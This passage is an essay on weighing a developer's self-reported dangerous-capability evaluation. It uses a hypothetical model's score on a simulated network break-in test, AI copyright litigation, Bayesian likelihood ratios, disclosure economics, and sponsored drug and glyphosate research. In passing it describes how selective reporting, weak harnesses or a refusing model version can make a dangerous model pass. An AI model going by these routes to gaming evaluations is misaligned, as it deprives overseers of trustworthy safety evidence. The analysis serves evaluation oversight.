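This objection is strong if the Times wanted to prove that ChatGPT often reproduces articles for ordinary readers, because a few successes from a very large number of attempts would prove almost nothing about that. It is weak if the Times wanted to prove only that the model can reproduce them at all. A single long and accurate passage would then be strong evidence, provided the prompt had not already supplied the words, and the number of failures would matter much less. Breaking the terms of use would not change what the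 model had produced, though it might have legal consequences for the Times.

The same distinction would apply to Marlow. If a critic got Marlow 4 to complete 12 of the 20 simulated break-ins, Marlow could fairly ask how many tries that took and how much help the critic gave. But it could no longer base its case on its own engineers' three successes. A success is usually better evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one, since weak elicitation can explain a failure.

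To judge how often software produces a result, a court also needs to see the attempts that failed to produce it. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a suit by book authors in California, OpenAI asked for all the prompts the authors' lawyers had tried, including those that had not produced useful answers. A magistrate judge granted the request, but a district judge overturned that order in August 2024, reasoning that the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case, which the law protects. The authors had to disclose the prompts behind the examples in their complaint but could withhold the rest. The ruling makes sense as protection for lawyers' work, but it also allows the selective reporting that Kozinski worried about.

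Developers can claim legal protection for tests of their own software if lawyers directed the testing. In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminates against them, and they have asked for the company's bias tests. According to Cen and colleagues, Workday withheld its internal audits because its lawyers had directed them. It argued that the underlying data was protected too, since a lawyer had chosen which fields to include. The court asked for further arguments before deciding. The court did accept Workday's statement that it had no evaluation data for one of its tools because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", although Workday's own fact sheet described statistical testing for bias.

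If courts keep accepting such answers, a company may be better off in a lawsuit if it never tests its product or routes every test through its lawyers. Something like this happened in K.W. v. Armstrong, a case about software that Idaho used to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. The plaintiffs asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, but the state had never run any and had received legal advice to halt testing during the suit. The lack of tests did not help the state, because the court found the tool unlawful and ordered regular accuracy testing.

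The best evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT is probably OpenAI's logs of user conversations, rather than either side's prompts. In December 2025, the court in the Times case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of these conversations with the users' identities removed. Like payroll records in a discrimination suit, the logs were not made to help either party. They can show how often users received copied articles in the period they cover. They may be less informative about earlier periods, because OpenAI did not preserve all its logs during the first year of the suit. They also cannot show what the model would do for someone who tried harder than those users to get copied articles.

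A record written before a dispute can still be poor evidence on the question before the court. In Kadrey v. Meta, another copyright suit, authors asked for the raw data behind the examples Meta had used to refine its Llama models. The judge refused, relying partly on a technical paper in which Meta had described that raw data as "massive compared to the datasets actually used". The paper predated the request, so Meta was unlikely to have tailored the description to it. But Meta had written the description to explain why it preferred a smaller number of good examples, not to estimate how much work it would take to hand over the data.

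### Proposed Rule 707

In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if a witness offering the same conclusion would have to meet them. The drafters wanted to stop parties from avoiding those requirements by leaving out the expert.

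The federal judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the dissenting vote and later argued that existing rules already cover such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the rule could make it harder to use routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. In June 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent the draft back for revision and further study.

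The rule is not in force and may never take effect. Its drafters still have not settled what it should cover. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software output. In early November, Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

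The proposed rule would not require anyone other than the developer to validate the software, because it borrows its standards from Rule 702, which has no such requirement. Hearings under the new rule would probably force vendors to disclose error rates and validation studies, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). An opponent could then see who ran the studies and raise Kozinski's question about independence.

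Rule 707 would not have changed the outcome in Chubbs or Pickett either, because both were state cases and the federal rules do not bind state courts. Prosecutors in such cases also usually present DNA results through an expert, and the proposed rule does not cover results presented that way. If Marlow had to defend its break-in score in federal court, it would probably send one of its engineers to testify, and Rule 702 would apply as it does now.

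## How provenance changes the probability

A regulator can weigh Marlow's reported pass with a likelihood ratio, the measure that TrueAllele estimates for DNA. The ratio is the probability of getting a report if a claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A reader multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a report with a ratio of 1 neutral, and such a report should not change any reader's belief.

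### One test by a neutral tester

Suppose a neutral tester runs the break-in test once and publishes the outcome whatever it is. Marlow 4 passes if it completes fewer than 10 of the 20 break-ins. Assume, using invented numbers, that a model truly below the threshold passes with probability 0.8 and a model above it with probability 0.05. A safe model might fail because it exploited a flaw in the scoring, and a dangerous one might pass because the harness was poor.

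A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, which is 16. A reader who began with even odds that the model is below the threshold now has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A reader who began at 10% ends at 64%. The ratio measures the strength of the report, so two readers can agree on it and still disagree about how likely Marlow 4 is to be below the threshold.

The calculation also treats the report only as a pass and ignores the score. Marlow's engineers recorded three break-ins, which is normally more reassuring than nine, although both count as passes. A fuller calculation would use the probability of each score.

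### Ten versions and one report

Now suppose Marlow runs the test itself and can try ten versions of it, with different harnesses, prompts or selections of tasks. If any version gives a pass, Marlow reports only that one. Developers have done something similar on the public ranking Chatbot Arena, trying private model variants before publishing a score. Assume for now that the ten results are independent, meaning that once a reader knows which side of the threshold the model is on, one result doesn't help them predict another.

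A model above the threshold fails all ten versions with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Marlow therefore has a pass to report about 40% of the time even though the model is dangerous. If the model is below the threshold, at least one pass is almost certain. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.5, which raises the probability that the model is below the threshold from 50% to only 71%.

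| Versions Marlow can run | Chance of a reported pass if the model is below | Chance if it is above | Likelihood ratio | Probability it is below, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 91% |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 52% |

One extra version reduces the pass's likelihood ratio by more than a third. With 50 versions, the report provides hardly any evidence, because Marlow would almost always have a pass to show.

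Readers seldom know whether a developer ran several versions and picked which one to report. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that Marlow picked from ten versions, and a 50% chance that it ran one and would have published either result. The probability of a reported pass is then 0.9 for a model below the threshold and about 0.23 for a model above it. The ratio is about 4, which gives an 80% probability that the model is below the threshold. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 2.5 with selection and 16 without, would wrongly give about 9, because most false passes come from the case in which Marlow selects. The calculation also assumes that Marlow is equally likely to select whether its model is above or below the threshold. If it is more likely to select when the model is above the threshold, the ratio is lower than 4.

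The ten results would probably not be independent in practice, since the same engineers would run them on the same model, and correlation between runs limits the harm that selection can do. If all ten always agreed, Marlow would have nothing to choose between and the ratio would stay at 16. If they all agreed half the time and were independent the other half, the ratio would be about 4 again.

But Marlow also designs the versions, so a reported pass can be even weaker evidence than the table shows. If one version has a computing budget so small that every model passes, Marlow always has a pass to report, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

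Likelihood ratios do not correct for any of this. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a talk on a blog about statistical method, argues that Bayes factors, which compare hypotheses in much the same way, fail to guard against selection. The warning is fair, because anyone who puts Marlow's chosen pass into the first calculation will get 16. The correct calculation uses the probability that Marlow would *report* a pass, which depends on how many versions Marlow could have run. The score doesn't show that number. The talk recommends preregistration, in which researchers declare a test before they run it, as medical researchers do in trial registers. A regulator could then count the versions instead of guessing how many there were.

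### When the developer reports a failure

The same freedom to select makes a failure more convincing. If a neutral tester runs the test once and Marlow 4 fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, in favour of the model being above the threshold. This raises a 50% probability to 83%.

Suppose instead that Marlow could run two versions and would have reported a pass from either. It would then report a failure only if the model failed both. The probability of this is 0.90 for a model above the threshold and 0.04 for a model below it, so the ratio is about 23 and the probability that the model is above the threshold is 96%. With ten versions the ratio runs into the millions, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally because it depends entirely on the ten results being independent. A regulator who thinks there is a 50% chance that Marlow selected from ten versions gets a more believable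 ratio of 7.7 and a probability of 89%, which is still higher than if the neutral tester had reported the failure.

This is the argument for giving extra weight to evidence against interest, a result its producer had reason not to publish. A reader who discounts everything Marlow publishes by the same amount will put too little weight on its admissions.

The argument works only if the failure is against Marlow's interest. Suppose Marlow wanted to impress security firms, so it ran ten versions and reported any in which the model completed at least 10 break-ins. A model below the threshold would produce at least one such result 89% of the time. The ratio would be about 1.1, and the admission would be almost worthless as evidence. A reader should check whether a developer is advertising a dangerous ability before crediting the developer with candour about it.

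### Whether suspicion can force disclosure

If readers know that Marlow may be hiding failures, they can punish it for leaving anything out. Two economics papers from 1981 argue that this threat can be enough to make a seller reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits his words, his best choice is to state the true number.

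Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom thought such models could also describe regulatory decisions and courtroom battles. In Marlow's case, a regulator who knew about all ten versions and saw one pass would assume nine failures, so Marlow would show every pass it had.

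This argument depends on the regulator knowing about the ten versions. Milgrom acknowledged a similar assumption in his own model, where the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not pursue, that economists could drop this assumption by making the number of results uncertain. He also found that full disclosure breaks down if the buyer can take in only a few of the results, because the salesman then shows the most favourable ones. A developer that summarises months of testing in a few lines of a system card could do the same.

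Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's earnings. One of his explanations was that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. Readers of a system card also often don't know whether the developer ran a particular test. Suppose Marlow runs the break-in test at most once and publishes only a pass. If the regulator knows that Marlow ran it, silence means failure, and the probability that the model is above the threshold rises from 50% to 83%. If the regulator thinks there is only a 50% chance that Marlow ran it, silence raises the probability to just 62%, so Marlow benefits from appearing not to have run the test.

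A later paper, *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, also finds that the pressure towards full disclosure fails when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023), the speaker also designs the test and can pretend that it produced no evidence. When tests often produce none, she chooses a pass/fail test, which shows only whether quality is above a cut-off. The regulator therefore has a reason to ask for the underlying score whenever a developer reports only that its model passed.

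One remedy is to make the existence of a test public even if the result stays private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement under which a developer could block an outside evaluator's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. Readers could then treat silence after a known test as bad news. The developer would not have to disclose tests that its own staff ran before the evaluator arrived.

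The theory also assumes that readers are suspicious of missing information, but experiments suggest they are less suspicious than it requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. A regulator judging a rare danger may also get little feedback.

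In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested selection more directly. Senders saw up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show at most one or three of them to a receiver, who then guessed the truth. As the pool grew, senders showed better evidence and receivers trusted it less, as the theory predicts. But receivers still guessed too high, even though the experimenters had told them the size of the pool. Readers of a system card usually don't know how many runs there were, so they may well do worse.

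In the same experiment, a minority of senders would not show misleadingly good evidence when the truth was bad. This supports leaving some probability for honest reporting, as the 50% calculation does, but it doesn't show that 50% is right for a company with a product launch at stake.

### Whether timing matters in itself

The calculations so far don't use dates, although Kozinski thought it important that research came before the lawsuit. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s over the related question of whether data supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it, which they call accommodation.

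Kozinski feared that an expert would shape evidence to suit an existing claim, while the philosophers fear that a scientist will shape a theory to suit existing evidence. Marlow could do either. It could not have fitted last year's score to this month's question, but it could fit its claim to that score, for example by setting the danger threshold at 10 after seeing the model complete three break-ins. Somebody can always find a hypothesis that fits the data afterwards, which is why Hitchcock and Sober (2004) write in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that "Accommodation is easy", a line Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*.

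Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, comes closer to Kozinski's view. He argues that data is less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if someone built the hypothesis to fit it. That is a reason to prefer an old score, provided the regulator, not Marlow, chose the threshold.

None of this gives weight to the date itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes the view that prediction is better in itself from the weaker view that successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters. John Maynard Keynes rejected the stronger view and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, which make it stronger.

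An example by the philosopher Patrick Maher helps explain the appeal of prediction. One person sees 99 coin tosses, recites them and adds that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the final toss. The first has shown only that he can copy a list, but the second made her predictions too early to have copied the results, so she almost certainly has a reliable method.

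Hitchcock and Sober explain the difference through overfitting, which happens when a theory fits the accidents of one data set so closely that it does badly on new data. They suggest that accommodation is faulty only if it fails to guard against overfitting. An example from the philosopher Colin Howson shows that it need not be faulty. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the sample. The data supports this hypothesis well even though the hypothesis came from the data, because a standard method left no room to adjust it.

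The philosophers do not discuss AI evaluations, but their reasoning applies to them too. If the regulator settles the method in advance, as Jasanoff proposed for courts, Marlow can do little to fit the result to the question, even when the test is made for the inquiry. Marlow can still select from scores that predate the inquiry, and if it files any pass it finds among ten of them, the ratio is still about 2.5.

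### Two evaluators with the same tasks

Suppose a regulator asks for a second evaluation of Marlow 4. Both evaluators report a pass, and both would have published a failure. If their results are independent, the regulator can multiply the two ratios to get 16 × 16 = 256, which gives a probability of 99.6% from even odds. If the second result was bound to match the first, the ratio stays at 16.

Evaluators can come close to the second case without speaking to each other. Suppose both use the same 20 simulated networks, and a bug makes 12 of them impossible to break into. No model can break into more than eight, so every model passes, however dangerous it is. The bug will mislead both evaluators even if they have different employers, funders and harnesses.

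A shared data source has the same effect. If both evaluators analyse transcripts that Marlow supplied, an error in the transcripts will appear in both reports. If Marlow gives both evaluators a version of the model that refuses hacking requests, new tasks will not help much. The TrueAllele papers had a similar weakness, because one developer took part in nearly all of them.

Even partial dependence greatly weakens the evidence from a second pass. If the two results are certain to match half the time and are independent the other half, two passes have a ratio of only about 27, much closer to the 16 for one pass than to the 256 for two independent passes. Two independent tests would rarely both miss a dangerous model, so almost all the remaining risk comes from cases in which one mistake misleads both evaluators. A regulator choosing a second evaluator should therefore look for one with different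 tasks, its own access to the model, and different funding.

### A discount for the person or for the method

Marlow could object that this penalises it for who it is, since three break-ins out of 20 is the same score whether its own engineers or a university recorded it. It could argue that the regulator should criticise the harness if it was poor, and count the score in full if nobody can find a fault. Some philosophers object similarly to judging a theory by how its author arrived at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jarrett Leplin, who doubts that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" can matter so much to the standing of the theory.

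The fall from 16 to 2.5 came only from the ten versions and the rule of reporting any pass. It did not depend on Marlow's character, so the objection fails. A university that followed the same rule would get the same discount, as would a campaigning group that ran ten versions hoping to make Marlow 4 look dangerous and published only a failure. Marlow's motive matters only while the other runs are hidden, because it gives the regulator a reason to suspect selection.

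If Marlow discloses every run, the regulator no longer has to guess at its motives, and this part of the discount disappears. Suppose Marlow ran three versions. If the regulator hears only that at least one gave a pass, the ratio is about 7 and the probability that the model is below the threshold is 87%. If Marlow shows all three results and two were passes, the ratio rises to 54 and the probability to 98%. If only one was a pass, the ratio falls to 0.7 and the probability to 41%, so the full record is mild evidence that the model is dangerous.

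The disclosure has to be complete. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring a fixed number of results does little when the sender has many more to choose from, because the sender can fill the quota with good ones. They also doubt that a direct ban on selection could be enforced, because selection is so hard to detect. A regulator would need some way to check the disclosed results against what was actually run, such as a plan filed in advance or records of the computing used.

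Requiring testers to disclose every run may also discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a decision about whether to withdraw a product when the tester has a lower safety standard than the decision-maker. Under some conditions, both are better off if the tester can test in private and choose what to reveal. An earlier version (Herresthal, 2020) shows that a tester whose every run is visible may stop early, even when further tests could help both sides. A regulator that requires disclosure of every run might therefore also set a minimum number of runs.

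Publishing every run does not correct a fault that all the runs share. If Marlow's harness is so poor that 40% of dangerous models would pass, a single pass has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, even if Marlow ran the test only once and published everything.

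## What science has measured about sponsored research

The calculations for Marlow used invented numbers, but real ones are available from medicine. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors and regulators rely on, and researchers have compared those trials with others since the mid-1990s. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a drug company wants its trial to find an effect, whereas Marlow wants its break-in test to find none. Marlow is more like a pesticide maker defending its product's safety, and the long dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate was partly about tests that such companies had commissioned.

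### How often company trials favour the company

The main comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that pools the evidence on medical questions. It includes 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

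Company-sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 other studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for fuller reporting of trials, summarised the review as showing that company studies also find fewer harms. The review doesn't support that, because it had only four papers on harms and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

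The reviewers then looked at whether the quality of the trials could explain the industry bias they had found. They used the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random and kept track of people who dropped out. Company trials did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. Lundh and his colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the industry bias.

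This makes it harder to judge Marlow's report by inspecting its method. A sponsor can influence the outcome by choosing the question or by withholding a whole trial, and a checklist applied to a published study may catch neither. The review also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83, but a careful reader can correct for this by reading the data before the summary.

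The figure of 1.27 isn't enough to tell us how much to discount a company's result, because two very different explanations fit it. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of independent trials are then favourable, and a favourable one has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to 80%. Company trials would be favourable 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time. If the extra favourable results all come from drugs that don't work, company trials are favourable for 47% of those drugs. A favourable company trial then has a likelihood ratio of 1.7, which raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to only 63%.

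But companies may test more promising drugs. If that explains the whole difference, the ratio stays at 4, and because more of the tested drugs work, a drug with a favourable company trial has a 91% probability of working. Readers therefore can't tell from the 1.27 alone whether to discount a favourable company trial heavily or not at all.

In August 2026 Cochrane still listed the 2017 version, which covers papers up to 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports newer figures for 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials with only industry funding and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both groups took company money, so these figures can't show how independent trials would have turned out.

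### Two accounts of the same trials

A better comparison would hold the drugs constant. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) did this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* by comparing Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files with medical journal accounts of the same trials.

A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register in advance every trial it intends to use in its application. The trial's protocol fixes how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company must then report the results by that method and give the raw data to FDA statisticians, who check the analysis. Researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

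| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Journals published 51 of the trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of the full set positive. On average, the drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journal articles than in the FDA's data.

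Unpublished trials explain only part of the gap. In 11 cases the drug had failed on the outcome named in the protocol, but the article presented a more favourable result as the main one. Nine of those articles left out the failed outcome. Marlow would be doing the same if it registered the break-in test, got a bad score and then published a report about a different hacking test.

In the table, 97% of the trials that the FDA judged positive led to a positive article, compared with 31% of the other trials. A positive article therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of the FDA having judged the trial positive. All three articles that reported a disappointing result agreed with the FDA. That fits the argument for trusting evidence that goes against its source's interests, although three articles are too few to prove much.

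The FDA's and the journals' accounts both described trials that drug companies had run to win approval, so a difference in funding cannot explain the gap between them. The accounts differed in how much freedom anyone had between seeing the data and reporting it. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them. Their method would also miss any fault in a trial's design, since it would affect both accounts equally.

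Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found 30 trials, half of which the FDA had judged positive, about the same share as before. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The exaggeration in the average effect had fallen by half.

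Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began to require trial registration, and in 2007 Congress required companies to register trials and report their results. The researchers think these changes played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. The sample is also small. Five of the six trials that remained unpublished tested one drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions can greatly affect the result.

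### Heart trials before and after registration

Preregistration may help even when the main funder has nothing to sell. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American public agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

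None of the earlier trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, before publication, while all of the later ones were. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Without that requirement, they could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main outcome.

The best evidence for this explanation is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they might have claimed success in nearly half of these trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

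Kaplan and Irvin also report that company co-sponsorship was unrelated to whether a trial found a benefit. The evidence for this is weak, because companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, leaving almost no trials without company support for comparison, and many of the earlier trials have no record of whether a company was involved. Still, nearly all of the 23 found no benefit, so company support did not prevent disappointing results once researchers had to commit in advance to the outcome they would measure.

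This before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the change, because all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, and other things also changed around 2000. The institute took a more direct part in designing and running trials, and ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

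The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This difference appears to explain only part of the fall. Among the trials in the paper's list that counted such events, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

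*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 study, found that only 33 of 120 very large trials showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. The early heart trials look unusually successful by comparison, but two out of 25 is low even for very large trials, so registration is probably not the only explanation.

### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced and Bayer now owns. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessment.

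Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests that each agency had cited on whether glyphosate damages genes or chromosomes, one of the ways a chemical can cause cancer. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that manufacturers had commissioned, while IARC relied mostly on published ones. One of the 95 company tests found damage, compared with 89 of the 122 published tests.

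Charles Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto over Roundup, so his paper is open to the same suspicion as the manufacturers' tests. But he took his counts from tables that the EPA and IARC had published, and anyone can repeat the counts. His figures also allow a fairer comparison than the overall totals, because the two sides had favoured different kinds of test.

| Type of test | Company tests finding damage | Published tests finding damage |
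|---|---|---|
| Gene mutation in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Micronuclei (a sign of chromosome damage) in live mammals | 1 of 29 | 10 of 20 |
| Direct DNA damage | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
| All other types | 0 of 13 | 19 of 27 |
| All | 1 of 95 | 89 of 122 |

More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, where hardly anyone finds an effect of glyphosate. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Several companies needed a test for their own brands, but Benbrook points out that they ran dozens more after meeting the requirement, and that these tests are among the cheapest available. Fifty negative results of this kind provide little more evidence than the first few. Marlow could produce an equally long list of negative results by running an easy-to-fail hacking test 50 times.

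More than half of the published tests were for direct DNA damage, which the companies hardly examined. Both sides ran a fair number of micronucleus tests in live mammals, where the gap is smaller but still very large. Damage was found in 3% of the company tests and 50% of the published ones. The choice of test therefore explains some, but not most, of the disagreement.

The rest may have causes other than company bias. Academic journals prefer positive findings, so the published tests may exaggerate the danger, as antidepressant articles exaggerated the benefit. The tests also used different doses and products. Company laboratories sometimes observed damage but classed the test as negative, for instance because the dose had been unrealistically high, and that judgement may often be right. Benbrook admits that nobody can know how many tests either side ran but never released.

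The EPA and IARC also asked different questions, so they might have reached different conclusions even from identical evidence. The EPA concentrated on pure glyphosate and on the amounts that ordinary people get from food. IARC gave much more attention to the formulated weedkillers that people spray and to the heavier exposure of farm workers. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects that IARC considers only hazard, meaning whether a substance could cause cancer at all, and ignores the risk at realistic doses. The dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI similarly involved two different questions, whether ChatGPT can reproduce articles and whether it often does.

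Regulators reply that a commissioned study can be more trustworthy than a journal article. Pesticide safety studies must follow good laboratory practice, a set of rules that American regulators introduced after discovering falsified work at a testing laboratory in the 1970s. The laboratory has to write a protocol in advance, keep its raw data and submit to checks by its own quality unit and government inspectors. The regulator can then examine the raw data, which few journal articles allow. In 2019 the EPA called its evaluation "more robust" than IARC's, which considers only published data, in a passage that Bayer quotes on its website.

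The reply is a good answer to concerns about fabrication and careless records, but a laboratory can follow every rule and still run a test that is unlikely to find harm. Similar rules for AI evaluations would confirm that Marlow 4 completed three of the 20 break-ins and how many times the engineers had tried, but not that the computing budget was large enough. Scientists in the EPA's own research office and on an outside panel it had convened also found problems with its classification of glyphosate, according to Environmental Health News' *New analysis raises questions about EPA’s classification on glyphosate weed killer*.

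### The ghostwritten review

Monsanto also influenced the published literature. In 2000 three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, signed a review article that found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an internal Monsanto email in which an employee suggested saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing" while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

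The journal retracted the review in late 2025, as Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) describes. The editor objected mainly that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write it without being named as authors, and also that its conclusion on cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. According to Nestle (2026), the retraction notice added that Monsanto may have paid the authors without the article disclosing it. Bayer replies that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions, and Williams's college found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

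In July 2026, 66 scientists called on the journal to reverse its retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the editor identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have supplied them, and that later reviewers who had those studies reached the same conclusion as the retracted paper. Ten of the 66, including the lead author, declare work or legal involvement connected with glyphosate.

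Ghostwriting does not make a conclusion false. But the review contained no new experiments, so much of its value to readers came from the belief that three independent experts had examined Monsanto's evidence and agreed with it. If Monsanto wrote the text, the review was closer to the company agreeing with itself, and it should have added very little to the studies it summarised.

Some of the later support has a similar weakness. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed their editorial, and a 2016 assessment by four expert panels, whose first author was Williams. In 2018, three of Williams's papers on glyphosate received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. Separate assessments by regulators in several countries are better support, although Benbrook notes that they draw largely on the same company studies.

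The retraction may make little practical difference to the EPA. A spokesman told The New Lede that the agency's updated assessment, due for public comment in 2026, will not use the review (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Registration has the most support. The antidepressant results that companies had to report under a registered protocol were far less favorable than those published in journals. In the heart trials, success became rare once researchers had to name their outcome in advance. Neither study was an experiment, but they used different methods and both suggest that results look better when those running a trial can choose what to report.

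The case for requiring raw data is hard to separate from the case for requiring a protocol, because the FDA demands both together. Voluntary sharing clearly does not achieve much, since only five of the 409 heavily cited industry trials had made their data available to others.

Full reporting of results improved after journals and Congress began to require it, though more than half of the negative trials of newer antidepressants still had no accurate journal article. Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the American government had failed to collect over $5 billion in potential fines. They favour a format called Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. By 2022, more than 300 journals had offered it, but few major medical journals had.

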